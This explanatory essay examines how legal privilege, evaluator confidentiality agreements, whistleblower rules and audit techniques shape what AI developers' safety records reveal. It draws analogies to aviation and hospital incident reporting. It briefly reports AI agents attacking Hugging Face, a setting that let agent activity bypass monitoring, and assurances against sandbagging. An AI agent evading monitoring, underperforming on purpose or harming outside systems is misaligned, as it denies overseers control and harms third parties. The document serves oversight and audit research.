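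In a US lawsuit, the chatbot company might then be able to black out its in-house lawyer's remarks at the launch meeting, but it might have to show them to the Commission. US courts generally do not treat a disclosure as a waiver of privilege if the company objected and an authority forced it to comply, so the company's lawyers would tell it to object before handing anything over. They might also tell managers to put sensitive questions to an outside law firm in Brussels. That would protect the advice but exclude the lawyer who works with the engineers every day from the discussion.

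### The terms outside evaluators accept

Most outside checks of AI developers still depend on private agreements. METR, a nonprofit, has been unusually open about the terms of its own. When it published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed that it had worked under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. Sato, a METR staff member, later wrote that METR had redacted details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He said the redactions had not affected the conclusions or the tone.

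METR (2026) repeated the disclosure in June, when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. It had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the evaluation only for confidential information, and it changed none of its conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight."

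The contract may also have had a legal advantage for OpenAI. An evaluator who has promised confidentiality, and whose text the company can check, looks more like Dow's auditor than like someone who would pass information to the company's opponents. The terms that make an evaluator less independent could therefore help a company keep work-product protection over what it shares. Nothing public suggests that OpenAI intended this, and protecting trade secrets is reason enough for such a contract.

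Besides approval rights, another weakness is that auditors may have to rely on a company's assurances. For its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR sent OpenAI a list of questions and got answers to the most critical parts five days later. OpenAI assured METR that it had not artificially suppressed the model's relevant abilities and that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results. METR assumed these statements were true and said it had not verified them. Such an assurance is only as reliable as the company's internal record. If an engineer had seen contradictory evidence and mentioned it only on a call, whoever answered METR's questions could have honestly given a false assurance.

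Anthropic has shared more, letting METR (2026) read an unredacted version of its report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. In a separate review, METR noted that Anthropic's February report on automated research relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey, and said it had not judged whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* on the pilot states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

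### Anthropic's redactions in November 2026

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access" and would publish its own risk assessments. Anthropic said it could not make everything public because some information was commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors.

A METR team spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team studied internal performance data, computing use and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor had the chance. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about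 twice as fast as before, although they would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR's team had found most informative. Readers therefore could not check much of the report's reasoning. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

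Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That is a competitive and safety reason, not a claim of privilege. A judge can order a company to give trade secrets to the other side's lawyers and forbid them to pass the secrets on, so the redacted evidence would be open to discovery if it became relevant to a lawsuit, though privilege might protect a lawyer's memo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggested that Congress subpoena the full report. He accepted the redactions as necessary for there to be a report at all, though he would have liked fewer.

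METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Brinsa writes, Anthropic described a significant speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

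The public report thus understated the acceleration, mainly by leaving out the doubt in the private one. Nobody has shown that lawyers chose the wording, and a company that wanted to deceive its evaluators would not have given them both versions. The episode also complicates the case against precise claims, because METR could correct the public statement because it included a number. If Anthropic had written only that AI was making research "significantly faster," that would have been true whether the acceleration was 1.3 or 2.5, and the evaluators would have had nothing to dispute.

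Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing for herself, had warned of a related problem in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* argues that nobody can develop safety standards while outsiders have to rely on opaque judgment, and that companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that an auditor could verify. Financial auditors spent decades developing shared rules for what counts as a misstatement, but an AI evaluator who sees every document still has no such rules for deciding whether "not yet by a factor of 2" was a misstatement.

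### What a whistleblower may pass on

An employee who thinks a published report is misleading could bypass these arrangements and go to the authorities. The chatbot engineer may tell a regulator what she saw, including the 31 missing warnings, since facts are not privileged. But the privilege over the lawyers' memo belongs to the company, and the Supreme Court held in 1985 that management holds the power to waive it. If she sends the memo to an agency without permission, the company can demand it back. Agencies often have separate staff screen such papers so that investigators do not read anything that could taint their case.

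Federal law gives whistleblowers more freedom to disclose trade secrets than privileged communications. An SEC rule bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency, but it makes an exception for privileged communications with lawyers. It makes no exception for trade secrets, and a 2016 federal law protects an employee who reveals one in confidence to a government official or her own lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. An Anthropic employee who suspected a violation could therefore give regulators much of what the company kept out of METR's report more safely than a memo from its legal department.

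SB 53 protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act to California's attorney general or to federal authorities, but only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* uses the same definition. The engineer might hold such a job, but her finding is not about a catastrophic risk. California's older whistleblower law covers more employees and more kinds of wrongdoing, but it does not stop an employer from punishing someone who breaches lawyer-client privilege.

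Company lawyers have the least freedom to disclose what they know. The American Bar Association's model rules let a lawyer reveal a client's confidences to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury. California, where most of the leading US developers have their headquarters, allows this only when the harm would result from a crime. Releasing a chatbot that sometimes omits a drug warning is unlikely to be a crime, so a California lawyer who had read the test results and advised against the launch would probably have to stay silent.

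## How an auditor can detect an edited or incomplete record

An auditor who can read everything a developer has kept must still decide what the absence of warnings means. Suppose someone at the developer has a serious safety concern in 20% of model launches. Suppose also that, when employees write freely, written dissent appears in the files for 80% of those launches. It also appears in the files for 10% of the other launches, because people sometimes object to small things.

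Out of 1,000 launches at such a company, 200 involved a serious concern, and the files for 40 of those record no dissent. Another 720 files record no dissent because nobody had a serious concern or wrote down a minor one. An auditor who reads a file without dissent can therefore lower their estimate of the probability of a serious concern from 20% to about 5% (40 out of 760).

At a second company, lawyers have taught employees to write cautiously, and dissent appears in only 25% of the files where someone had a serious concern. That leaves 150 such launches with no recorded dissent. When an auditor finds no dissent in a file, the probability that someone had a serious concern falls only to about 17% (150 out of 870), so the auditor has learned almost nothing from reading it.

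If s is the share of serious concerns that reach the file, the probability that a clean file is missing one is 0.2(1 − s) / [0.2(1 − s) + 0.72]. A clean file looks the same at both companies, so auditors have to estimate s from other evidence. Several tests can help them find a missing concern or estimate how much the files usually leave out.

### An invented launch file

Suppose the chatbot's developer sanitized its launch file before auditors arrived. It contains a report on 300 test conversations of no more than 50 messages each, in which every drug warning appeared. According to the minutes, managers approved the release and nobody objected. The file does not mention the 500 longer conversations, the 31 missing warnings or the five-week fix.

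The auditors first compare drafts with final versions. They ask for the editing history of each document, list every figure, finding or recommendation that someone removed or weakened, and ask the editor why. Here the history of the test report begins with a finished document that someone pasted in one afternoon. This proves little, because many people write in one program and paste into another. The published safety report is more useful because it notes that reliability "may vary in extended conversations," which nobody could have learned from the 300 short conversations in the file.

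The auditors match the company's computer logs to its reported tests, because comparing drafts cannot recover a warning that an employee softened before typing it. They look for logged tests missing from the reports, which someone may have left out, and for reported tests missing from the logs, which may never have been run.

Drug inspections are a useful analogy because inspectors already detect edited or incomplete records. FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-64* (2026) describes an inspection of Ava Inc., a drug manufacturer in Illinois. One instrument's automatic log showed no activity from September 23 to 30, 2025, although the company's records showed drug tests on it then. An analyst said the system often crashed. Inspectors also found "trial injections," practice runs that used real drug samples. In one case the analyst got results outside the permitted range, repeated the test, and reported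 only the passing result. Ava blamed an operator for breaking its procedures, but one of those procedures called for trial injections and excluded them from the raw data.

The chatbot company's logs show that it ran 500 conversations, some 200 messages long, four days before the 300 short ones. Someone has deleted the results, but the company still has the model, so the auditors repeat the test and find 28 missing warnings. Their task would have been harder without the clue in the published report, because a team might run 400 tests in a month and report 25. Most of the other 375 would be debugging, so an employee could hide a bad result by labeling it as debugging.

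### Meetings, messages and privilege claims

Next, the auditors compare calendars and video-call records with meeting minutes. They find a 90-minute meeting titled "Long context" two days after the unreported test. Six people were invited, including a company lawyer, but there are no minutes. Most company meetings have no minutes, so the auditors can use this gap only to decide whom to interview. The calendar shows who was invited but not who came, and it doesn't record conversations in corridors.

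To find gaps in messages, the auditors count messages by day and channel and compare the totals with those from earlier launches rather than ordinary weeks, because people write more before a release. This team's messages rose to about 350 a day before the last two launches, but fell to 60 a day after the unreported test. The team may have moved to calls or spent two days in the same room. If the company deletes all chats after 24 hours, the auditors can't make this comparison unless the system keeps a count of deleted messages.

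The pattern of privilege claims can point to the same dates. To see it, auditors need a list of the withheld documents with dates, authors and subjects. They may have to negotiate for this list, called a privilege log, because companies usually prepare one only for lawsuits. Of the 40 documents the chatbot company withheld from that quarter, 22 date from the four days between the long test and the short one. But real legal questions become more common before a launch, and companies often claim too much privilege out of habit, so a cluster does not prove concealment.

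### Interviews and known incidents

Auditors can learn about unwritten warnings by interviewing employees separately and asking each one the same narrow questions, such as how long the longest test conversation was. Suppose four people heard an objection and each has a 40% chance of mentioning it. If their answers are independent, the chance that at least one mentions it is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. If all four agreed on an account with a manager beforehand, that chance may be no higher than 40%.

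In the invented case, the engineer describes the disappearing warnings, her colleague remembers "about thirty" failures, and their manager recalls only "some edge cases." *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) warns that employees may censor themselves when evaluators are present or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators cannot see. Former employees may speak more freely, although some have a grudge. The FDA told Ava to have both current and former employees interviewed, preferably by a qualified outsider.

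The last test starts with faults that came to light after a release. The auditors collect users' complaints and incident reports, look for the earliest sign that an employee knew of each fault, and check whether the launch file mentions that fault. Three complaints about missing drug warnings would lead them to the engineer.

Across many launches, this test gives an estimate of s. Suppose employees knew in advance about ten faults that later caused incidents, and the launch files mention four of them. The estimate is 40%, which would leave a 14% chance that a launch with a clean file had a serious concern. But with only ten cases, the true share could plausibly be from 12% to 74%. Hindsight can also make a vague remark look like a warning. The method is weakest for catastrophic risks, because there may be no past incidents to trace.

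By the end, the auditors can report that the company left a 500-conversation test out of its file and that at least two employees knew warnings had gone missing. They still can't tell whether someone hid the result or a busy team never wrote it up.

### How much access the tests require

No settled standard tells AI auditors which of these checks to perform. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four "AI Assurance Levels," which differ mainly in how far the auditor has to trust the company:

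| Level | Evidence the auditor can use | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access to the model, company statements, a few interviews | Any intentional concealment |
| 2 | Samples of test logs, decision records, interviews across departments | Problems outside the samples, long-running concealment |
| 3 | Detailed logs, continuing access to safety-related messages, all relevant staff | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
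| 4 | Tamper-evident logs, several audit teams, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

No AI audit had gone beyond level 1 when Brundage and colleagues wrote. They estimate that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and that a level 2 audit might cost $1 million or more. They recommend level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers and think level 3 might become feasible in early 2027.

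At level 2, auditors repeat some of the company's tests, which can reveal that it reported only the favorable results. But they assume the areas they sample are representative. If they drew a random 10% of the chatbot company's test logs, they would have a 10% chance of picking the unreported run. The message counts in the invented audit would probably require level 3.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work inside the company continuously and combine direct access to its systems with interviews and documents. Cross-checking these sources makes a record harder to sanitize, because an employee who rewrites a report would also have to change the computer logs and persuade colleagues to give the same account.

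### Searching large records with language models

Auditors with full access may have far more material than they can read. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, they had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. According to Charnock and colleagues, the AI-assisted analysis cost roughly $400,000, and the investigators had to delegate much of the work to AI agents that were often unreliable.

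Lawyers face a similar problem in discovery. The law firm Redgrave tested a generative AI tool on 45,004 documents from opioid litigation. An expert read a random sample of 1,000 and judged 73 of them relevant. By the expert's judgments, the tool found 87.7% of the relevant documents (its recall), but only 28.6% of the documents it selected were relevant (its precision). An older machine-learning tool combined with human reviewers had 64.4% recall and 39.2% precision.

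*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found no clear advantage for generative AI over the older process. Human reviewers made the final choice only in the older process, where they rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant. Applying the reviewers' choices to both tools lowered the generative tool's recall to 59.5%, below the older tool's 64%. Cormack and Grossman helped develop some of the older methods they favor, but that does not change their point that the comparison was unequal.

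An auditor using a tool with 87.7% recall would have about a one-in-eight chance of missing a relevant message such as the engineer's. The real chance could be higher, because a worried remark in a chat may be harder to recognize than a document about opioid sales. The human disagreement also matters, because auditors have to agree on what counts as a warning before they can measure how many a tool has missed. Searching also can't find messages that someone has deleted.

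### Detecting evasive language

A program could also look for signs of evasion in a record's wording. Most research on this is about company executives speaking to financial analysts, so it applies to AI safety records only by analogy. *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls* (Larcker and Zakolyukina, 2012), an early study, labeled a call deceptive if the company later had to make a serious correction to its accounts. Its models, which counted types of words, identified these calls 6–16% better than random guessing.

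Newer methods have not clearly improved on this. Efe, Sapra and Ahmed (2026), in *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?*, compared 109 calls that preceded such corrections with 218 calls by similar companies. They scored each model by how often it rated a call from the first group as riskier than one from the second, so 0.5 is no better than chance. A model given the transcripts scored 0.628, while one given only public facts, such as a company's size and losses, scored 0.651. Adding the transcripts to the public facts did not detectably improve the score, but the sample was too small to rule out an improvement.

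A large language model did slightly better, at 0.665, but it could name the company in 66% of the transcripts even with names removed, so it may have remembered which companies got into trouble. An auditor who tests a detection tool on famous scandals could likewise mistake recall for detection. Efe and colleagues note that most corrections to accounts follow honest errors, so even predicting them perfectly would not prove that anyone had lied.

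Voices may carry more information than words. In *Lie to me*, Chen and Zhang (2026) tried to predict which of 1,039 calls would be followed by a late financial filing. A language model's ratings of evasiveness in the text scored only 0.55 on a similar scale, compared with about 0.89 when the researchers added voice data. But they did not compare this result with public facts about the companies, so some of the signal could reflect differences between companies. Voice analysis would be of little use for chat messages and test reports in any case.

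Detecting an evasive answer is easier than predicting trouble. In *EvasionBench*, Ma, Lin and Yang (2026) trained a model to sort executives' answers into direct, partly evasive and fully evasive, and its labels matched human labels on 84.8% of 1,000 answers. About half of its 152 errors were direct answers that it labeled partly evasive, usually because the speaker had hedged. A third of the answers were direct, so the model mislabeled nearly one in four of them this way. In one case, it wrongly labeled "We do expect it to occur soon" an evasive reply to a question about whether something would still happen. Safety researchers should hedge when their evidence is uncertain, so a tool like this could flag the most careful researchers as evasive.

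Lying is harder to detect than evasion. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 3,653 models, which averaged 74.4% accuracy when half the statements were false. Large language models had not raised this figure. When 90% of the statements were in one category, true or false, the models averaged 83.6%, less than the 90% a program would get by always guessing the larger category.

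False alarms become a serious problem in a large record. Suppose an auditor runs a detector on 10,000 messages, 100 of which are misleading, and the detector correctly classifies 74.4% of the honest messages and 74.4% of the misleading ones. It would flag 74 misleading messages and about 2,534 honest ones, so only one flagged message in 35 would be misleading.

An auditor cannot prove concealment from wording alone. An employee may write vaguely because they are uncertain, because they are following a company rule such as General Motors' list of forbidden words, or because they want to hide something, and the sentence can be identical in all three cases. If everyone follows the same writing rules, files on dangerous and harmless models may also look equally bland.

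Companies can also adapt to detection tools. *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening* (Cao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that companies whose filings had more machine readers used less of the negative language that algorithms look for. An auditor who sees a word such as "varies" can still reasonably ask for the underlying number.

### Records that are harder to sanitize

A developer can make later audits easier by adopting record-keeping practices from drug manufacturing. FDA's *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) recommends bound notebooks with numbered pages, because a missing page is easy to notice. A company can also number its blank forms, account for every one, and keep the spoiled ones with a written reason for replacing them. Failing results must stay in the file even when the company has a good scientific reason to disregard them. Under such a rule, the chatbot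 company could have argued that conversations of 200 messages were unrealistic, but it would have had to keep the 31 failures on file with that argument.

A launch form could require each tester to give the most serious reason against release and say whether they would delay it. An employee would then have to write "none" under their own name instead of staying silent. Testers could still copy a harmless objection from the previous form, and managers could choose agreeable testers or settle disputes aloud before anyone fills in the form.

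Auditors can check for this by looking at many forms together. In the opening example, 24% of launches at the frank company and 13% at the cautious one would produce written dissent. If launches are independent, the chance of 20 forms in a row without dissent is about 0.4% at the frank company and 6% at the cautious one, so such a run is about 15 times as likely at the cautious company.

Before a launch, each tester could record the probability of a specific event, such as users reporting at least ten missing drug warnings within three months. The system would lock and time-stamp the forecast. If testers gave such events a 5% chance in each of 40 launches, about two should happen. If nine did, the testers were probably badly mistaken or had understated their fears.

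A percentage is harder to soften than an adjective, but a forecast of 30% would also be useful to a plaintiff, so employees have a reason to write 5%. They could agree on low numbers in advance or choose events too vague to score. Auditors could reduce the vagueness by writing the forecasting questions themselves.

A computer can record every test as it happens, including who ran it and on which model. *AuditWeave* (2026) describes a log that makes later edits detectable by linking its entries in a chain. The system computes a short code, called a hash, from each entry and the hash before it. If someone changes entry 40, its hash no longer matches the one used to compute entry 41's hash, which reveals the edit. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) recommends a related design that also makes deleted entries detectable.

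A company that controls the whole log could still rewrite it from entry 40 onward and compute new hashes. An outsider such as the auditor can guard against this by keeping a copy of the latest hash. FDA also advises drug makers to give the power to alter files to people who are not responsible for their content, and it objects to shared logins because they hide who made a change. At Ava, analysts shared a login and could delete data, and inspectors found deleted test files in a computer's recycle bin.

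Even a perfect chain covers only the records entered in it. According to Alston & Bird (2018), the FDA has found companies that switched off automatic logs during an inspection, ran "unofficial" tests, or recorded work that nobody had done. An AI tester could similarly run a model on an unlogged machine. At Anthropic, METR found that changing one setting could route an AI agent's activity around the monitoring system. Auditors can look for unlogged tests by comparing the log with the company's total computing use, but a test of 500 chatbot conversations might use too little to notice.

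## Confidential safety reporting in aviation and healthcare, and its use for AI

Auditors look for warnings that employees left out of the record. A government can also give employees less reason to omit warnings by promising not to punish people for what they report. US aviation has worked this way for fifty years and US hospitals for about twenty, though both are only analogies for AI developers.

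### NASA's reporting system

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington hit a mountaintop after its crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning TWA's pilots.

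The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976. The FAA pays for it, but NASA runs it. The FAA recognized that its enforcement role "would discourage the aviation community from trusting and using the new program," according to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*.

Pilots send most of the reports, but anyone may send one, including controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. According to FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA's staff first look for reports of crimes and accidents, which they pass to the authorities with the names still on them. For every other report, they stamp the strip that carries the reporter's name and return it to the reporter without keeping a copy. They also delete any other detail that could identify someone.

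The strip is the reporter's receipt. If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if four conditions hold:

- The violation was unintentional.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
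- The pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the day they learned or should have learned of it.

A separate regulation bars the FAA from using the report itself for enforcement, again unless it concerns a crime or an accident. The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

NASA usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in all. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 53% of the 8,846 reports it received in February 2026, and mechanics sent 3%. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the system's database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. Because reporting is voluntary and most reports never enter the database, researchers can use it to learn how a hazard arises but not how common it is.

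### Programs inside airlines

In an Aviation Safety Action Program, employees report to their own airline. A committee with one member each from management, the employees' side and the FAA reviews each report. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Action Program* (2020), the members decide by consensus, but the FAA's member makes the final decision on apparent violations if they cannot agree.

If the committee accepts a report, the FAA takes no action against the employee who sent it and the airline may not use the report for discipline, though the employee may have to complete extra training. The committee excludes reports of reckless or knowing violations, and of what the FAA calls the "Big Five": criminal activity, substance abuse, controlled substances, alcohol and intentional falsification. The FAA and the airline can use everything in a Big Five report against the employee.

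The committee may see employees' names, so employees rely on limits on how others use their reports rather than on anonymity. If the airline rejects a safety improvement that the committee recommended, the program's manager records the recommendation and the reason for rejecting it, which is the kind of record that lawyers handling data breaches try to prevent.

Flight-data monitoring uses recorders to collect data on routine flights, so it does not depend on anyone's willingness to report. The airline's analysts look for trends, such as unstable approaches to a particular runway. The airline keeps the data on individual flights and gives the FAA summary statistics and a description of any corrective action. In *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), the FAA promised not to use these data for enforcement, except in cases of criminal or deliberate acts. Airlines and pilots'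 associations had said they would stop taking part without such a rule.

That promise did not cover public disclosure. Airlines still kept even the summaries on their own premises, according to the FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022). This document updates a 2003 order in which the FAA agreed to keep the summaries confidential. A wider FAA program that pools voluntary safety data now covers operators responsible for 99% of US operations, according to the FAA's *Supporting Statement A*.

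### Who can still obtain the reports

The U.S. Code bars the FAA from publicly releasing reports from the airline programs or flight-data monitoring unless the reports no longer identify people or companies. In 2024 Congress extended this protection to information submitted for a safety management system, even one that regulations require. Under federal regulations (eCFR), the FAA must make five findings before it can promise to keep other voluntarily provided information confidential. One is that disclosure would discourage people from providing such information.

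These rules restrict government agencies, but not a court hearing a passenger's lawsuit against an airline. AVweb's *FOQA* lists civil discovery as a separate concern, and judges have disagreed about whether safety reports are protected from it. After an American Airlines jet crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, a federal court in Florida recognized a limited privilege for the airline's safety action reports. After a Comair jet crashed in Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006, a federal court there refused to recognize one. Airline employees have therefore filed large numbers of reports without a firm guarantee that injured passengers would never read them.

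### Whether reporting made flying safer

The risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008. The Flight Safety Foundation credits this drop to a joint government and industry team that chose and carried out safety improvements, not to reporting alone. NASA acknowledges that no one can know how many accidents its reporting system has prevented.

Individual cases give clearer evidence. Pilots said in voluntary reports that terrain alarms sometimes went off when there was no danger, so pilots were learning to ignore the warnings. Analysts worked out what triggered the false alarms, and reports of them fell after the industry made two changes, according to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*.

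The number of reports is a poor measure of safety. Reports to a program for charter operators fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) could not rule out that operators had become safer or that employees had become less willing to report.

Safety reports achieve little if nobody acts on them. On January 29, 2025, for example, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. In *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, Price (2026) found that people had filed an average of more than 18 reports a year about close calls between airplanes and helicopters near the airport. The reports described helicopters flying too high and controllers doing two jobs at once, both of which also happened on the night of the crash.

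Position data pointed to the same danger. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) reports that from January 2018 to February 2025, an airplane and a helicopter came within 1,000 feet of each other 4,067 times and within 500 feet 348 times. FlightGlobal reported an earlier count of 15,214 "close-proximity events" over a shorter period. Price noted that a close encounter had no standard definition.

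According to the Washington Examiner's *NTSB*, the FAA mostly reviewed these events one at a time to see whether someone had broken a rule. Price also told investigators' superiors at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) that air traffic staff feared retaliation and that managers "often discouraged filing reports because it made the facility look bad." Formal protection had not removed that pressure. The Army's safety system had no reports of near misses from the area.

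### What the law protects in hospitals

In the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, Congress gave hospitals stronger protection than airlines have. A hospital can join a patient safety organization, a federally listed body that collects and analyzes reports from many providers. Material becomes "patient safety work product" if the hospital develops it for the organization and sends it there, and if it could improve care. The hospital's deliberations within its system for handling such reports also qualify.

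A patient who sues cannot obtain this material, and the hospital generally does not lose the protection if someone discloses it. After reading it privately, a judge can allow its use in a criminal case, but only if it contains important evidence of a crime and that evidence is not reasonably available elsewhere. The act gives no immunity for the medical error itself.

Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the intended dose of a drug:

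| Evidence | Can the patient's lawyer get it? |
|---|---|
| The chart entry recording the dose | Yes |
| The same entry, after the hospital sends a copy to the safety organization | Yes, from the original chart |
| The nurse's testimony about what happened | Yes |
| An analysis, written for the safety organization, of why the drug's label misled the nurse | No |
| An incident report that state law also requires | Often, but courts disagree |

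Congress excluded original medical and billing records from the legal protection for safety reports so that hospitals could not hide them by sending them to a safety organization. Patients can still use these records to prove what treatment they received, and other doctors can still read the medical records.

The dispute over the table's last row reached the Florida Supreme Court in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital*. In 2004, Florida voters had amended the state constitution to add a right to see records of "adverse medical incidents". Jean Charles sued the hospital on behalf of his sister, who had suffered a severe neurological injury, and asked for such records. The hospital handed over some reports but withheld others that it had placed in its patient safety system.

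An appeals court sided with the hospital in 2015. The state supreme court reversed that decision in 2017, holding that the reports were not protected because Florida law required the hospital to create and keep them. It also held that the federal act did not override the voters' amendment. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

Federal health officials had taken a similar view in 2016, advising that records a provider needs to meet outside obligations do not qualify for protection. But in 2012 an Illinois appeals court protected the pharmacy chain Walgreens' incident reports from a state regulator. In 2024, in a case about BayCare Medical Group, the federal appeals court that covers Florida rejected a requirement that a document's sole purpose be to inform a safety organization. A hospital employee writing a report may therefore be as unsure of its protection as an engineer writing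 to a company lawyer.

### Whether protection improved care

The health department's inspector general found in 2019 that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organization. Of those, 80% said its feedback had helped prevent later harm. That is encouraging, but it is the opinion of hospitals that chose to take part, and there was no comparison group.

Two other inspector general studies looked for harm in the records of Medicare patients and checked whether the hospitals had noticed it. Hospital reporting systems had captured 14% of the harmful events in October 2008, just before the rules implementing the act took effect. Hospitals captured about half in October 2018, but the second study also counted other ways of detecting harm, and hospitals had adopted electronic records in the meantime, so the act may explain little of the difference. In the earlier study, staff most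 often failed to report an event because they did not think they were supposed to report that kind of event, a problem that legal protection does not address.

### Telling patients at the University of Michigan

The University of Michigan's health system reduced its legal costs by telling patients more about their injuries. In 2001 it began to investigate injuries promptly and explain its findings to patients. It apologized and offered compensation if the care had been unreasonable; otherwise, it explained why the care was reasonable and defended itself against any lawsuit. Staff used the findings to prevent similar injuries. State law still protected the hospital's internal peer reviews, so patients didn't necessarily get every document behind the findings.

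In 2010 Allen Kachalia and colleagues compared claims before and after the program was fully in place, using data from 1995 to 2007:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters (monthly average) | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters (monthly average) | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

Total liability costs, adjusted for the number of patient encounters, fell by about 59%. Kachalia and colleagues cautioned that malpractice claims were falling across Michigan late in the period, so the program may not have caused all of the decline. A 2018 study of similar programs at four Massachusetts hospitals found that claims or legal defense costs improved at some of them and that liability trends worsened at none.

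These results weaken the argument that candor after an injury must be ruinous, but candor may be riskier for an AI developer than for a hospital. Michigan could decide on its own to admit fault and pay because it employed its doctors and insured itself, and a developer can usually make that decision too. However, a medical error typically injures one patient, while the fault that makes the chatbot drop a drug warning may affect everyone who has long conversations with it, so an honest explanation to one user could lead to thousands of claims.

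### A protected database for AI incidents

Under a system like NASA's, the chatbot engineer could report the missing warnings to a neutral body, which would remove her name and alert other developers whose models might have the same fault.

Several proposals contain parts of this idea. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, March 2025) called for standard reports of AI flaws, legal protection for outside researchers who test in good faith, and a center to pass reports to every affected developer. That month the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a sharing center for AI security threats under the Department of Homeland Security. The engineer's finding about the forgotten drug warning would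 probably fall outside that center's work because it is not a security threat.

Cybersecurity law offers a model for the legal terms of such reporting. Under a 2015 act, companies can send certain threat information to Homeland Security without waiving privilege, and a 2022 act gives similar assurances for the reports it requires from critical industries. Both acts deal with sharing information but not with producing it, as Schwarcz and colleagues point out, so a company that never wrote up its investigation has little to share.

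California requires incident reports under SB 53 but exempts them from public records requests. From 2027, the state will publish yearly summaries of the reports without names. The exemption does not stop an injured user from demanding the developer's own copy of a report in a lawsuit. As of December 2026, no US AI law appears to give developers a general privilege for their own safety analysis.

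### A privilege for self-criticism

Courts could create such a privilege without a new statute, and a few have tried. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal court in Washington, D.C., refused to let a patient's family see the minutes of staff meetings that reviewed the patient's care. The judge thought doctors would stop criticizing one another if lawyers could quote them. Other courts turned this reasoning into a "self-critical analysis" privilege.

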